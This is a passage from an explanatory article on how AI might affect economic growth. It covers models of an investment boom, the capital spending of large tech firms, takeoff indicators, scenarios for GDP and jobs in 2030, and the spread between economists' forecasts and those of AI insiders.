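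In *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), as in the BIS model, AI shifts income to owners who save a lot, but the effect on investment is the opposite. More saving lowers the return that investors require, which supports high share prices and so encourages companies to build. AI also does the work of extra labour, so the return on capital falls more slowly than it normally would.

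In his model, the economy can settle in one of two states: one with little capital and no AI, or one with a lot of capital and a lot of AI. Optimism can move it from the first to the second, but a loss of confidence along the way can send it back. If AI is productive enough, only the second state exists. If equipment becomes obsolete too quickly or borrowing costs too much, the second state may not exist.

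The two models differ because Caballero's firms can always sell what they make, so only the supply of funds can limit their growth. His result supports the idea that firms can grow by selling to one another, but only while investors keep expecting the growth to continue.

### What today's AI investment implies

The current data-centre boom is a partial test of how much investors will commit. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

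| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The spending is worldwide, so the second row somewhat overstates its weight in the US economy. None of the companies has issued a formal forecast for 2027, so the figures for that year are Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

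Sums like these would be enough to start a physical takeoff if machines could already do all the work. In Binder's formula for the transition, investing 2.4 percent of output a year in a self-expanding automated sector doubles total output in 7.5 years. But today's investment is going into chips and data centres, which can't yet build more of themselves.

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI has to become for this investment to break even. If the $155 billion of 2022 just replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the five companies had $620 billion of capital. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. Suppose their capital jumps to x times its old level in the first year, after which they only replace what wears out. Then

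0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x = 2,452 / 620

and x is 2.7. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity, so they must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold. That sector made up about 3 percent of output, so the gain adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030.

The paper then assumes an even chance of another boom of the same size in each of two further years.

| Further booms | Assumed chance | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
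|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. The others depend on the assumed odds, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Even 58 percent over seven years is just under 7 percent a year, far short of explosive growth.

One estimate of longer-run growth, inferred from share prices, is about 7 percent a year. Investors seem to require a return of about 8 percent but accept a dividend yield of 1 percent, so they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. The economy as a whole would approach that rate only once AI made up most of it.

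The calculation shows what companies would have to believe, and they could be wrong. If they are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in *The AI investment race*, the same formula gives a 1.9-fold productivity gain, which adds about 3 percent to GDP. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, the gain adds less than 1 percent. Wachter and Wachter reply that the implied productivity gain is large even if each company expects to be the only survivor, ranging from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle.

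According to BIS's *Progress and peril*, companies' spending on AI is growing faster than their earnings, and some have started to borrow. Chip makers and data-centre owners also buy stakes in AI developers, which in turn commit to buying chips or computing power. This arrangement lasts only if someone other than these firms eventually pays. BIS compares the boom to the canal, railway and dotcom manias, in which a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay and a recession followed.

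Whether investors recover their money depends on how much more computing customers buy as its price falls. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that for decades demand has risen just fast enough to keep information technology's share of the economy roughly constant. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. If the historical pattern held for AI, its share of output would stay near 3 percent, below even the 8 percent in Wachter and Wachter's most cautious scenario.

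## What growth data and forecasts show so far

Official US statistics don't yet show a takeoff, even though AI capital spending is large and rising. The most systematic check is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page also called the Takeoff Tracker. Each month it compares twelve US indicators with their past behaviour. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity" and concluded that it was not near.

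### Twelve signs of a takeoff

The readings below are from June 2026.

| Indicator | In a takeoff | Evidence of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Rises | Neutral: near its historical average |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Rises | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Growth of output per hour worked | Rises as machines replace labour | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Rises as capital earns more and people expect to be richer | Neutral: high, but within the usual range |
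| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Strong: still rising along its old trend |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Approaches 100% | Neutral: flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | Reaches 100% | Neutral: flat, below its peak earlier this century |
| Computers and similar equipment, as a share of business equipment | Rises | Mild: back to the level of the early 2000s |
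| Software, as a share of software and R&D | Rises | Mild: rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D, as a share of business capital | Rises | Strong: still rising along its old trend |
| Growth of energy use | Rises | Neutral: near its historical average |
| Growth of electricity generation | Rises | Mild: slightly above its historical average |

Neither of the two supply-chain indicators, which bear most directly on whether machines can copy themselves, is rising. To illustrate capital's share across a supply chain, suppose a $1,000 server includes $500 of parts. Its maker pays $300 in wages and keeps $200 as a return on capital, while the parts makers pay $200 in wages and keep $300. Capital then receives $500, or 50 percent of the price. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making the server, its parts and the materials in them without any paid labour.

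The lab scores an indicator by simulating how it might have moved if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 percent counts as mild. Five of the twelve indicators scored mild or strong, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

That excess is weak evidence for a takeoff. Both strong readings come from indicators that were already rising long before modern AI, and the method counts any rise since 2010 as evidence of one, whether or not the rise has sped up. The rising capital share means that workers' share of income is still falling, but this continues a trend that predates modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

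### What GDP shows late or not at all

New technology usually takes years to affect productivity. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compendium of published estimates, reports Goldman Sachs's finding that past productivity booms started about 20 years after the breakthrough, once around half of businesses had adopted the technology. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for only a few tasks.

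GDP also misses some gains altogether. If a family replaces a $2,000-a-year tutor with a $240-a-year AI subscription, recorded spending on tutoring falls by $1,760. Unless statisticians treat this as a fall in the price of tutoring, output appears to shrink, even if the child learns just as much. GDP excludes most of the work that people do for themselves at home with AI's help.

Conversely, a boom in data centre construction could be mistaken for the start of a takeoff in growth, because construction adds to GDP immediately, before the AI has made anyone more productive.

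Poor measurement could hide a gain in growth of a percentage point or so a year, but it is unlikely to hide an industrial explosion. An economy whose factories doubled every year or two would need far more energy, and energy use doesn't depend on how statisticians value products such as tutoring apps.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published the most detailed attempt to connect AI's abilities to GDP in September. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a task model in which AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. To a good approximation,

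rise in productivity = 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. m is the share of people's work that AI can affect, and d is the share of that work they actually do with AI. a is the productivity gain from each use, measured as a natural logarithm, so a doubling counts as 0.69.

In mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put m at 14 percent and d at 10 percent, so AI was involved in 1.4 percent of work. With gains of 35 to 57 percent on each use, productivity should be only 0.3 to 0.4 percent higher than without AI. Ordinary fluctuations in the data can hide an effect that small. The neutral readings on the Takeoff Tracker are therefore expected for now under all three scenarios, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027.

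| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
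| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, productivity rises 13.4 percent and GDP rises by more than twice as much. The difference comes mainly from extra capital, since every task that moves from a person to a machine needs equipment. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to find other occupations, and unemployment rises while they search.

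Growth in the substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Even in the extreme scenario, growth stays below the 20 to 30 percent that counts as explosive. It would also fade as AI ran out of new cognitive tasks to take over, unless robots then began to do physical work. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out robots.

Faster research contributes almost nothing even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, research gets a fixed share of GDP on top of its usual trend, so a 5 percent rise in GDP lifts productivity growth only from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. New ideas also don't help AI take over more tasks. These assumptions rule out the research feedback that drives explosive growth in the models by Aghion and colleagues and by Davidson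 and colleagues, so the result is not evidence against those models. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound.

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it estimates in *What will our economic future look like?*, so it has an interest in the subject. Its figure for how much work AI affects comes from use of its own product, Claude. According to the paper, the company will use the model to help choose which research on job losses to fund and which policies to propose. Eighteen economists commented on a draft, including Moll and Tonetti, whose own forecasts are more cautious, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. Some of the economists thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible.

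### How much capital the scenarios need

Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 percent, the supply of capital rises by 3 percent. This is more than would be expected from past saving, but they chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and pay for with money from around the world. They also tested other values. The table compares GDP and the average wage in 2030 with their levels in an economy without AI.

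| Extra capital when the return rises 1% | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, scarce capital cuts the GDP gain by about a third and makes the average wage fall instead of rise. Workers lose tasks to machines, and the machines they need for their remaining tasks become expensive.

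Even under the standard setting, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. To reach that level from mid-2026, it would have to grow by about 16 percent a year, faster than South Korea's record of 13.2 percent. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so investment would have to average roughly three quarters of GDP, compared with a quarter in the economy without AI. Some of that money could come from abroad, and cheaper equipment would reduce the amount needed. But the model leaves out saving decisions and the time it takes to build things, and it treats chips, offices and power lines as a single kind of capital. Its extreme scenario is therefore a better guide to how much capital very capable AI would require than to how quickly the economy could supply it.

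### What Americans expect

In August, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation.

The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent. Anthropic says about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

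Nobody in this survey forecast GDP, but respondents to an earlier survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did. They were academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the general public. The median forecast in all five groups was growth of 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the 2 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

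The two surveys may have reached different people, and opinions may have shifted between them. But the gap between 2.5 and 5.3 percent also suggests that many people who expect very capable AI haven't worked out how it would affect output, or don't believe it would raise output as much as the model implies. In a summary with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute reports one reason: power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

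The median AI company employee gave the same growth forecast as the median economist, so the results don't show a simple split between economists and the AI industry. The very high forecasts come from a smaller group of prominent industry insiders.

### Forecasts side by side

Cunningham lists 14 estimates, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The table shows some of these estimates alongside forecasts by three insiders whom Moll and Imas quote: Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

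| Forecast | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| **Economists and official bodies** | **Added by AI** |
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 points |
| International Monetary Fund, for Europe, 2025 | 0.2 points |
| OECD, for the most exposed rich countries, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 points |
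| **Simulations of full automation** | **Total** |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30% |
| **AI insiders** | **Total** |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more |
| Douglas | 100% (the economy doubles in a year) |

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than the world now produces in ten years.

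Some of these estimates are for productivity and others are for GDP, and a given rise in productivity usually leads to a larger rise in GDP. The simulations show how fast the economy would grow if certain assumptions held. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent by assuming that AI can do everything within 20 years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he doesn't expect growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Korinek worked on both the 2.8-point estimate and the 18 percent simulation, which differ mainly in their assumptions about how much AI can do.

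Acemoglu's estimate, which was influential in 2024, shows how much growth forecasts depend on their inputs. He took an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and assumed that firms would profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Assuming average savings of 27 percent on labour costs, he calculated that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.71 percent over the decade. The modest scenario uses nearly the same reasoning and reaches that level by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work instead of about 4 percent, with a much larger gain on each task. Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario therefore comes from different expectations about AI and its adoption rather than from economic theory.

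### A bet and a track record

Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth in real GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. This is a much safer claim than their baseline of 4 to 5 percent, since they would win even if growth reached 12 percent. The bet still sets them apart from the boldest insiders and from the extreme scenario, whose continuous growth rate of 15.4 percent equals 16.6 percent over a full year. They would lose if growth continued at that pace.

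A win would say little about the longer run, because full automation could arrive too late to raise growth before the bet ended.

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

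The forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it had already reached $100 billion in July.

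This record is good reason to doubt any low growth forecast that depends on AI improving slowly. It is a weaker reason to doubt Moll and Imas's forecast of single-digit growth, because they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. The revenue equals about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from other countries.

Under the Anthropic formula, better AI alone isn't enough to produce the productivity gain in the extreme scenario, which is 4.4 times the gain in the substantial one. AI's wider reach accounts for a factor of 1.7, more frequent use for 1.5, and larger gains on each use for 1.8. If forecasters had underestimated only AI's reach, the gain would rise from about 3 percent to about 5 percent. Todd's results are strong evidence that many people underestimated what AI can do, but they don't measure how much work people will hand over to it or how much that will raise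 output.

The modest and extreme scenarios imply almost the same GDP today, so the absence of a GDP boom has not proved the cautious economists right. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI improves, how quickly it spreads and how much it raises productivity. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

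### Why the two camps don't persuade each other

Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. An engineer whose agents now write most of the code may find it hard to picture a hospital or a building site where little has changed. They also suggest motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth equations as possible causes.

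Coey attributes much of the problem to the economists' models. AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists respond with papers in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Papers based on past automation can't persuade someone who expects AI to be different from it.

The same evidence can therefore make both sides more confident. An AI researcher who sees a benchmark go from unsolved to nearly solved in a year concludes that the remaining bottlenecks will be overcome too. An economist notices that productivity growth hasn't changed despite this progress, and concludes that the bottlenecks must lie outside what the benchmark measures.
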